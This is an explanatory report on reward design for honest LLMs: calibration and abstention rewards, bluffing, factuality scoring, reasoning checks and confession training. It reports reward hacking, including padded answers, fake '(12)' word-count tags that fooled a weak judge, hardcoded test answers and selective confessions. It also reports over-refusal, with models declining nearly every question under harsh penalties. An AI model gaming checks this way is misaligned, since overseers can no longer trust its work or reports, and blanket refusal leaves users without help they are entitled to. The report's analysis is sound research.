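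The averaging also explains why a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence accurately. Stating 90% means accepting a bet at every threshold up to 0.9. If the answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the bets between 0.7 and 0.9 lose on average. Stating 50% would turn down the bets between 0.5 and 0.7, which gain on average.

Tan and colleagues call a scheme weakly non-hackable if it meets their three conditions with ties allowed, so that misstating confidence or giving up might do as well as an honest attempt but never better. They proved that a scheme is weakly non-hackable exactly when it is a threshold average of this kind plus a fixed bonus for correctness, whatever the stated confidence. (Adding the same constant to all rewards changes nothing.) The bonus is 0 in RLCR and 1 in the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gives every threshold a weight of 0.

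The main step takes a few lines. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the true chance is p, the average reward is p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q), and it must peak at q = p. Its slope there must therefore be zero, so

g′(p) = −f′(p) × p/(1 − p).

When slightly higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer, it must lower the reward for a wrong answer by p/(1 − p) times as much, which is the exam penalty at threshold p. The weight w is the slope f′ of the reward for a right answer. The bonus comes from the requirement that a better chance of being right should never lower the reward. If a model states its true chance p, its expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers. A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one, even when confidence is near zero. The logarithmic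 score fails this requirement because its weight, 1/t, has an infinite integral near zero.

A developer who picks a safe confidence reward is thus deciding, knowingly or not, how much each level of caution matters.

### Training a model to respect a threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the threshold idea to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*). They first drew a random t for each problem, stated the penalty in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. This failed, as the refusal rate hardly depended on t and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a refusal can never score better than a guess. They suggest that the changing thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn one coherent policy.

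They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over thresholds, which again gives RLCR's formula. A program later decided when to refuse by comparing the confidence with t. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the trained model got 39.5% right when it answered everything, against 36.1% for the same model after ordinary right-or-wrong training. Its calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18.

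The share of good decisions at t = 0.5 measures abstention more directly. A decision is good if the model answers when its answer is right or declines when its answer would be wrong. The model with ordinary training made good decisions on 38.8% of the problems, barely more than if it had always answered. After training on the threshold average, the share was 78.2%. Declining every problem would have scored 60.5%, so the model had learned something about which of its answers were likely to be right.

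When Wu and colleagues put most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, the ratio of right to wrong answers improved more as the threshold rose, but accuracy was 36.4%. That run also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

### What stated confidence says about frontier models

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions about obscure topics. They compared it with large commercial models that were simply asked to state their confidence. The table shows the share of good decisions at a 50% threshold, along with the shares for always answering and always declining.

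| Model | Always answering | Always declining | Following its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 45.5% | 54.7% |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 93.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 94.2% | 54.0% |

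For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the threshold made almost no difference. Its calibration error of 0.45 is about what near-constant certainty would produce, so it would have guessed on nearly every question it got wrong. GPT-5 did much better: it would have answered at most 27% of the questions wrongly, compared with 56% if it had answered them all. These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. The figures also rest on confidence levels the models gave when asked, and a model may decline more or less often in conversation than those levels suggest.

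Wu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that a model can learn calibration on mathematics and carry it over to factual questions. The improvement is real, but a model that is right 6% of the time should decline almost every question, and this one would have declined only about half.

### Saying that a problem has no solution

A fixed reward of 0 suits "I don't know" because that answer makes no claim about the question. "This has no solution" is a claim that can be true or false, so a good reward should distinguish showing that a problem is impossible from giving up on it. Rewards can also lead a model to claim that a solution exists when it doesn't.

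*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this second problem with small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a goal. If the facts are x and y, and the rules are "x and y give z" and "z gives the goal", then the goal follows. If the second rule is instead "w gives the goal", the goal doesn't follow, because nothing gives w. The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The proof or list is the certificate, and a program can check it.

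Suppose the model answers "derivable" with a faulty proof. If the goal does follow, the verdict is right and only the proof is wrong. If it doesn't, no valid proof exists and the model is bluffing. The checker receives the same verdict and a failed proof in both cases, and only an answer key could distinguish them. A reward computed from the verdict and the proof alone must therefore be the same for both, so any partial credit for failed proofs also goes to bluffs.

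On these puzzles the developer could simply give no reward for a faulty certificate. When Bottman and Oblomkov did that, their models stayed honest, calling between 90% and 99.5% of underivable goals underivable. But some true verdicts have no certificate to check. For example, passing tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, though a single failing input proves that it has one. Any reward for the verdict "correct" therefore also goes to the model when the tests miss a program's bug. To imitate this situation in a controlled setting, Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded answers of "derivable" that lacked a valid proof.

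When does honesty survive such a reward? Take a goal that doesn't follow. Let D be the reward for bluffing, E the reward for a valid refutation and F the reward for a failed one, and let p be the chance that an attempted refutation is valid. An attempt earns pE + (1 − p)F on average. It beats the bluff when

p(E − F) > D − F.

In the main experiments, D was 0.6, F was 0 and p started at 0.77, so E had to exceed about 0.78 for an honest attempt to earn more than a bluff. With E = 0.621, an honest attempt earned 0.48 on average and a bluff earned 0.6. In all three runs at this setting, the share of honest verdicts fell from about 99% to 2% or less within 40 training steps. With E = 0.97, an honest attempt earned 0.75 on average, and the share of honest verdicts ended at 96% or above in both runs.

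Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition in seven settings, and no run that satisfied it at the start ended with honesty at 20% or less. Some runs that started just below the threshold also ended above 20%, because p can rise during training. With E = 0.737, an attempt initially earned only 0.57, and honesty dropped in all four runs, in one as low as 6%. But because the checker rewarded only valid refutations, the model got better at writing them. Once p reached 0.86, an attempt earned 0.63, more than the bluff, and the four runs finished between 68% and 85% honest. In four control runs, a lottery replaced the checker and rewarded attempts at random at the same initial rate. All four ended at 1% honesty or less. This suggests that a developer who wants a small reward in the end could start with a larger one and reduce it once the model has improved. That schedule worked in the few runs that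 used it.

A larger reward for the honest verdict is not always safer. In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter coding model had to label Python functions correct or buggy and supply a failing input for the buggy ones. It received a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct", whether or not the function was correct. Before reinforcement learning, it caught 66% of the bugs and labeled 80% of the correct functions correct.

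| Reward for a valid failing input | Bugs caught after 100 steps | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.817 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 93% | 45% |

At the highest reward, the model reported bugs in about half of the correct programs. The condition above compares payoffs only on buggy programs, so it does not predict these false reports. Each row comes from a single run.

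"Bluff" suggests that the model has the right answer but gives another. To test this on the puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning began. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, the same probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones at least 92% of the time, so these models still contained information that their verdicts no longer reflected. All the models in these experiments had under 4 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger models.

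### Unhelpful refusals

Rewards for abstention can easily produce a model that declines almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started with an accuracy of 70%. With a penalty of about 9.4, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 90%. In both runs with this penalty, the model learned to decline at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

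The reward formula doesn't require that, because on a problem the model always solves, answering earns 1 and declining earns 0. The model probably learned a general reluctance to answer before it learned which problems it could solve, since answering at the start earned an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9.4, or about −2.1, across all problems. Once it had stopped answering, training had no right answers left to reinforce. The refusals at t = 0 that Wu and colleagues saw may have a similar cause.

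Milder penalties did not have this effect. With a penalty of about 2.9, close to the value of 3 for t = 0.75, the model still answered 94% of the problems, and its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose above 75%. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. This was one run, but it suggests that a developer can base the threshold on the model's current accuracy and avoid setting it much higher.

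Training on stated confidence avoids the danger more thoroughly, since the model always has to write an answer and a program shows it only if the stated confidence is at least a threshold t. If users complain about refusals, the developer can lower t without retraining.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will withhold many right answers at a strict threshold. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and t is 0.75. It declines all of them, which prevents about 30 errors but also withholds about 70 correct answers. That is the best policy if an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a bad one if the harm and good are equal. Checking the answers doesn't determine that ratio. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the application and its users, and they settle for stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

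They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out much of what a helpful person would say. A model with only a vague idea of Kalai's birthday could answer that it is in autumn, which is true and more useful than a refusal, but an exact-match checker would mark that answer wrong.

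## Rewarding long answers for factual accuracy

Rewards for calibration and abstention compare one short answer with an answer key, but many questions need a longer answer. A good answer to "What is Bellevue Hospital?" might make thirty claims, and no key lists all the acceptable ones. Researchers therefore have a program check each claim against documents and combine the results into one score. The score is a simple fraction, but language models make two of the decisions that go into it.

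### How a program checks a long answer

The usual method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to grade biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE extended roughly the same method to other subjects by using web searches, and VeriScore limited it to claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

A language model first splits the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, "Bellevue opened in 1736 as an almshouse" becomes two claims, one about the date and one about the purpose. Where one claim ends and the next begins is a matter of judgment, and the model's decisions vary from run to run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers also read 300 of the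 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

A program then searches for evidence on each claim. The search determines what evidence the later steps can use, but it does not judge the claim. VeriScore uses ten web search results per claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

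Next, a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This model, often called a verifier, is a model judge with documents to consult, which makes its job easier than judging from memory. It did fairly well in the human check. VeriScore agreed with the two readers' consensus on 84% of claims, while the readers agreed with each other on 78%. Where the readers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

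In the last step, the only purely mechanical one, the program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. The result is the answer's factual precision, and one minus the precision is its hallucination rate.

Rejecting true claims usually does less harm in training than accepting false ones. But the rejections fall on claims that are hard to find evidence for, so training may discourage those claims even when they are true.

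The standard method also checks claims mostly one at a time, although a single web page may settle several. *EAVer* (2026) trains one agent to group an answer's claims, decide what to search for and reuse evidence it has already found. This could make checking more efficient, but a model still makes the decisions.

### Why precision is easy to game

An answer that makes four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 90%. A reward for precision alone therefore favours the first answer, even though most readers would learn more from the second.

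Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this effect at Meta before they began reinforcement learning. They had a model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested FAITH, a method that trains models on short answers. After training, the average length of the model's biographies fell from 274 words to three. Their precision, 37.4%, was the highest in the comparison, but they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

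One remedy is to set a target number of claims, K, and measure recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, the four-claim answer has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, while the longer answer scores 0.9 on both. A program can't look up the right number of facts to give about a hospital, so researchers usually set K to the median number of claims in a set of models' answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the models in the set could shift the F1 score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

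Rewarding longer answers creates a different problem, because a model could score well on both precision and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

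Padding of this kind can raise precision. If 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, its precision is 90%. Adding ten easy true claims about immigration law raises that to 28 out of 30, or 93%, although the two errors remain.

### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Earlier researchers had mostly used fact-checking scores offline, to sort finished answers into better and worse ones before training. Chen and colleagues wanted to use them online, to score new answers as the model learned. The existing checkers were open to gaming and also too slow for this, since VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds, using 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

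Let F be the number of supported claims in an answer and T the total number of claims. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. B is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, before training, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's preference. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

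Adding 1 to the denominator has the side effect of favoring longer answers, even without the detail term. The answer with four supported claims now scores 4/5, or 0.80, while the one with 18 of 20 claims supported scores 18/21, or 0.86. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at any fixed precision above zero, this first term rises with the number of claims.

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used a larger model to write 7,000 questions that resembled real users' requests but needed factual answers, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. They used 3,000 of these for the supervised training described above, which also taught the model to reason before answering. The other 4,000 were for reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, which compared four answers to each question. The judge for B was the original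 Llama model, which wrote its own answer and compared the new one with it.

They tested the trained model on six sets of questions: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography and the hard portions of FactBench and Factory. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, so the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points. The average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. With GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, as the judge, the new answers beat the original model's 54.4% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not make the answers less helpful overall.

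The gains appeared on all six sets, but final precision varied widely. On Biography, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims were still unsupported.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with different parts of the reward removed. The main results come from the version with λ = 0, which has no separate detail term.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers it to the original |
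|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded them with true, general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would have chosen this model over the paper's main model.

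Including the judge's preference largely fixed this, except when the reward gave detail a large weight. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, doubling the supported claims from 18 to 36 adds about 0.07 to the reward. That is most of the 0.1 an answer gets for winning the judge's comparison, so a model could again gain by padding its answers. Meta's reward therefore works only if it includes a model judge, which assesses the part of an answer's quality that can't be checked against documents.

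Chen and colleagues skipped human checks of the results because of the cost. They used different models to check claims in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers split answers into claims and searched the web for support, so they may miss the same errors.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods they tested, including Meta's. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, none substantially improved its factual accuracy on a shared set of tests.

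The test by Amatya and colleagues is weak evidence that Meta's method fails, because they were limited to 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. A full-length run might have done much better.

Their analysis of which answers get higher rewards does not depend on the length of training. They confirmed that answers with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from their version of Meta's model. However, these claims were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so the experiment shows that padded answers get higher rewards, but not that this training run increased padding.

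Relevance is also hard to score. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 11 to 15 points on general questions. But human readers agreed with only 55% of the removals, so the true drop is probably smaller.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

Models that reason at length before answering can be good at mathematics and still get many facts wrong. In Meta's tests of older models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found that most of R1's errors came from mistakes in its reasoning.

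A reward for the final answer cannot correct such mistakes directly and may reinforce them. If a model wrongly reasons that a film's director was born in Canada but still names the right film, the training program rewards the false sentence along with the rest of the response.

Li and Ng's method checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages that come with the training questions. A separate model classifies the sentence as supported by the passages (+1), contradicted by them (−1) or neither (0). A score of 0 is useful because reasoning contains many remarks, such as "Wait, let me check", that are neither true nor false. The method adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

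GRPO normally makes every word in an above-average answer more likely. Li and Ng's method also reverses this for any sentence that contradicts the passages, so the false sentence about Canada becomes less likely even if the final answer was right. In a below-average answer, the method encourages the sentences that the passages support.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the accurate one of two answers, the score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its mathematics scores improved too. The baseline model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary training would account for some of the gain. But Li and Ng's charts also show their method ahead of ordinary GRPO and of GRPO with the same factual reward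 but without the sentence-by-sentence reversal. Results on HaluEval stopped improving after 2,000 factual questions.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach but splits the reasoning into individual facts, as FActScore does. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checks each fact against passages retrieved from a knowledge base. The factual reward is the share of facts that the passages support, so a fact they don't mention counts the same as one they contradict. The full reward also adds 1 point for the right format and subtracts 1 for the wrong one. A correct answer adds 2 points, declining to answer adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1.

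After this training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave wrong answers to 57.7% of 300 sampled SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0%. The table shows how each part of the reward contributed. The share of correct answers is 100% minus the shares of wrong answers and refusals.

| Training reward | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
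| Format and facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but with −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

The model answered almost none of the questions correctly before or after training. It made fewer errors after training because the reward for the final answer had taught it to decline more often. Adding only the factual reward to the format reward made errors slightly more common. On a similar test in Chinese, adding the factual reward to the format and final-answer rewards raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

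These figures don't support Ren and colleagues' argument that checking the reasoning teaches a model the limits of its knowledge. The factual reward may help in other ways. When they added it to the format reward, the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 39.4% to 47.5%.

Amatya and colleagues tested a KnowRL model released by Ren and colleagues on 500 SimpleQA questions. It declined to answer 93% of them, compared with 10% for the original model. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but the reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it excludes declined questions.

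Both methods need evidence that fits the question. Li and Ng used questions that already had suitable Wikipedia passages, which is much easier than finding evidence for any sentence a model might write. *FARCA* (2026) also rewards the facts in a model's reasoning, but it weights each fact's score by a measure of reliability before averaging. Users may never see the reasoning, so these rewards matter to them only if better reasoning produces better answers.

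### A confidence for each sentence

A developer can have the model mark the claims it doubts instead of trying to make every claim true. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A reader or a program could then skip sentences scored below, say, 7. The reward does not punish a false sentence if the model gives it a low score.

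Each sentence receives a factuality score f between 0 and 1 from a model that reads it alongside evidence. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the main part of the reward depends on

f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. This is the logarithmic score from calibration training, extended to sentences that are partly true. It is highest on average when c equals the expected value of f. A confidence of 7 could therefore mean a 70% chance that the whole sentence is true, or certainty that about 70% of it is. A reader deciding whether to trust the sentence might want to know which.

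Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions about people, places and other subjects that users had raised with chatbots, using the top ten Google results for each subject as evidence. They then had the models rate sentences in fixed texts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibration error on biographies was 4.2 percentage points after GRPO training, compared with 25.8 after supervised training alone and 29.5 for LUQ, an older method that compares several answers to the same question. The new method was about 20 times faster than LUQ because the model needed to write only one answer.

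Calibration was somewhat worse when the model wrote its own sentences, with an error of 11.1 points on biographies. In this setting, the model could also earn a higher reward by filling an answer with obvious truths and rating its confidence in each as 10, or by not answering, as some models trained with the logarithmic score had done. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues added rewards for format and informativeness, and they report that the length and accuracy of the answers held steady.

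In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and a program uses these confidences to filter the claims before producing the text that the user reads. Part of the training rewards the model for the share of its claims that evidence could settle, since it could otherwise look reliable by making only vague claims. A model judge decides which claims qualify and whether the finished answer is relevant.

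### True claims that mislead

Suppose a patient with a history of stomach ulcers asks about a painkiller, and the answer lists six of its benefits without mentioning that it can cause stomach bleeding. All six claims are true, so factual precision is 100%, but the answer could lead the patient to take something dangerous.

Meta's first term gives this answer 6/7, or about 0.86. Adding either the warning or the colour of the tablets raises it to 7/8, or about 0.88. A recall score has the same problem because it counts supported claims regardless of which ones the patient needs. A filter for irrelevant claims would not help either, since all six benefits are relevant. The judge that compares whole answers might detect the missing warning, but only if it can identify the risk and its importance to this patient.

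Sentence-level confidence does not prevent this kind of deception. A model could mark each benefit 10 and be perfectly calibrated, even while predicting that the omission would mislead the patient. The list of supported claims would not show that prediction.

### When documents disagree or run out

Fact-checking also depends on the documents being right. If a government reports 200 deaths in a flood and an aid agency reports 1,500, a checker might approve either number, depending on which page the search returns. *ToE* (2026) describes a search agent that tracks how much evidence supports a claim, how much opposes it and whether any comes from an official or authoritative source. This at least reveals the dispute, but fifty websites may have copied the same mistake, and the official source may be a party to the dispute. An answer can avoid taking sides by reporting both numbers with their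 sources. A program could check that each organisation did give its number, but deciding whether both deserve equal space requires judgment.

New events cause a simpler kind of error, in which a true claim is marked unsupported because the sources are out of date. In one of their tests, Amatya and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which would not support the true claim that Argentina won the 2022 men's World Cup. Searching the live web shortens the delay before evidence of new events is available but doesn't remove it, and the same answer can then earn different rewards on different days. *ToE* gives its search agent a marker for claims about recent events, which could help a developer treat missing evidence for those claims differently.

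Some true claims, such as the name of a village's first schoolteacher, appear in no document that the search can reach. VeriScore counts an unsupported claim the same as a false one, so training a model on it discourages such details. One alternative is to penalise only claims that the evidence contradicts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with a reward of this kind, which gives the whole answer a single pass or fail depending on whether it contradicts the retrieved documents. That rule would pass an invented name for the schoolteacher as well as the real one.

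## Rewarding confessions of misbehaviour

Fact-checking deals with claims about the world, but a user may also want to know whether the model followed every instruction, took a shortcut or skipped part of the work, which a web search can't settle. The easiest source may be the model itself, if training can get it to give an honest account. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to do this with confessions. A confession is a second output, written after the main answer, in which the model reports where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect the method to work and report some early results in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*.

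### Two outputs with separate rewards

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates, and the model writes one that passes the developer's tests only because it contains the tests' answers. The training program rewards the model for passing, then prompts it for a confession and scores that separately. If the model admits what it did, it can earn the confession reward and keep the reward for passing the tests. Barak and colleagues compare the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

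A model that admits to cheating should keep its reward for passing the tests. Suppose passing earns 1, and the model earns another 1 if a judge accepts its report on whether it cheated. The judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. A model that passed by cheating then averages 1.9 if it admits it and 1.5 if it denies it. If an admission cancelled the reward for the tests, admitting would average only 0.9 and training would favour denial.

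A confession has two parts. In the first, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, such as the user's instructions and constraints, and analyses whether its answer met each one. For the date function, it might write that the code should work on any list of dates but fails to, because it only returns stored answers. In the second, the model lists uncertainties and conflicts, such as whether the user meant 03/04 to be in March or April, which the user never said. Listing the objectives makes it harder for the model to hide a fault by not mentioning it, because a judge can compare the list with the request and notice a missing instruction.

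A model judge scores the confession without ground-truth labels for what the confessing model did wrong, so the published reward is the judge's assessment and not a verifier's result. If an agent leaves an execution log, a program could check parts of the confession against it, but the method doesn't require a log.

Barak and colleagues count the lack of labels as an advantage because it lets a developer add confessions to every reinforcement learning task, not only to honeypots, which are artificial situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The model is then less likely to learn to confess only when a task looks like a safety test, and confession training can grow with the rest of training. But more training also gives the model more chances to learn what the judge wrongly accepts, and the method depends on lying to the judge being harder than telling it the truth.

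### Why honesty may be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues hypothesise that honesty is the easiest way for a model to earn reward from their judge, though they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool. They illustrate how training favours the easier strategy with a hard programming task, where a model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader therefore earns five times as much reward on average.

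Once the model has cheated, it can either confess or deny it. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and d the chance that it accepts a denial. Confessing earns more reward whenever v is greater than d. If the judge is as easy to fool about the cheating as the grader was about the code, d is 50%, so confessing earns more when the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions. The difficulty of the programming task no longer matters, because the model can show how it cheated without knowing how to solve the problem.

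Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, such as the line of code that contains the stored answers, and the judge has to check only that line. More blatant cheating is easier to prove this way. Refuting a denial is harder because the judge would have to search the whole answer for anything that might be wrong.

Early training may also help. If most of the model's early lies fail and most of its early admissions succeed, it will lie less and less often, and it may never discover the rare lie that would have worked. These early success rates can decide the outcome, as they did in the logic puzzles of Bottman and Oblomkov.

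Rewarding confessions doesn't give the model a reason not to cheat. In the programming example, an honest attempt averages 0.1 on the task and cheating averages 0.5, and the model can collect the confession reward either way, so its best policy is to cheat and then admit it. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. A developer could still use them to discard bad answers or repair a faulty test. Cutting the task reward of a model that confesses would be a mistake, because it would give the model a reason to lie again.

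### An experiment with a weak judge

To test the hypothesis, the OpenAI researchers trained a model against a weak judge model that was bad at counting. The trained model had to answer requests while keeping each sentence to a set number of words. The same judge graded both the answers and the confessions.

The model found a way to exploit this. When asked to write a chef's letter describing a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. As such tricks became more common, the judge got worse at noticing answers that broke the rule. Over the same training run, the confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100% accuracy on these answers. In its confession for the chef's letter, the model reported that it had described the sport as asked but had not met the word counts.

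The model's reports were also highly accurate when it had followed the rule, which suggests it had not simply learned to confess every time. The experiment is good evidence that a judge too weak to score a task can still be used to train a model to report honestly about it.

This example is also a favourable case for the argument, because a word count is either right or wrong, and a judge that can't reliably check a whole letter may still be able to check one sentence that the model points to. The model was also aware that it might have failed, since it had written in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact.

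### When a lie would earn more

Honesty earns a higher expected reward than lying when v exceeds d, or equivalently, when the judge catches lies more often than it rejects honest confessions. This condition is easy to meet for blatant cheating but harder to meet for faults that leave almost no evidence.

Suppose a model has to summarise a 200-page report, skims the last 50 pages and still writes a plausible summary. If the model claims to have read everything, a judge would have to read those pages closely to refute it, and might accept such claims 98% of the time. If the model admits to skimming, the judge might reject the admission 5% of the time because it can see nothing wrong with the summary. With a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, lying would earn 0.98 on average and honesty 0.95.

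A developer could penalise lies that the judge catches. In this example, any penalty above 1.5 makes honesty the better choice. But if the judge catches only one lie in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 49. With a penalty that large, if the judge wrongly accused just 1% of the models that had done nothing wrong, their average reward for saying so would fall from about 1 to 0.5. Some of them might then do better by confessing to something they had not done.

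A model could also hide serious misbehaviour by confessing only to a minor fault. The model that skimmed the report could admit that its summary ran slightly over the word limit without mentioning the pages it hadn't read. Every statement in the confession would be true, and a judge that had found one fault might not look for another.

Confusion causes a different kind of failure. A model asked for a distance in nautical miles might give ordinary miles because it thinks they are the same. If it then reports that it complied, it is being honest but wrong. The judge might share the mistake and reward the report, or notice the error and penalise a model that said what it believed. In practice, the reward depends on whether the report looks accurate to the judge, even though it is meant to reward honesty. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure in their confessions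 when it came from confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose.

An easily persuaded judge weakens the argument most directly. If a fluent excuse works as often as the truth, d rises to v and honesty loses its advantage. The judge in the word-count experiment was bad at counting, but that doesn't mean it was easily persuaded. A model that had learned to write "(12)" after a sentence might also learn to claim in its confession that it had counted every sentence twice. The model in that experiment didn't, but a judge that trusted confident explanations might have rewarded it for doing so.

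In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained judges to detect lies told by open models. On new kinds of lies, these judges barely beat models that were only given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat them. A stronger judge may therefore be a better choice than a specially trained one, although detection didn't improve steadily with model size.

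A judge can also believe admissions too readily. Training then needs enough examples of good behaviour to teach the model when it has nothing to confess. In a related experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained their coding model to report bugs, but trained it only on programs that had them. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs that it labelled correct fell from 80% to zero. This was a single run in which an exact checker scored bug reports, not confessions, but it shows how quickly a model trained to report faults can start reporting them in work that has none.

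### Confessions before and after training

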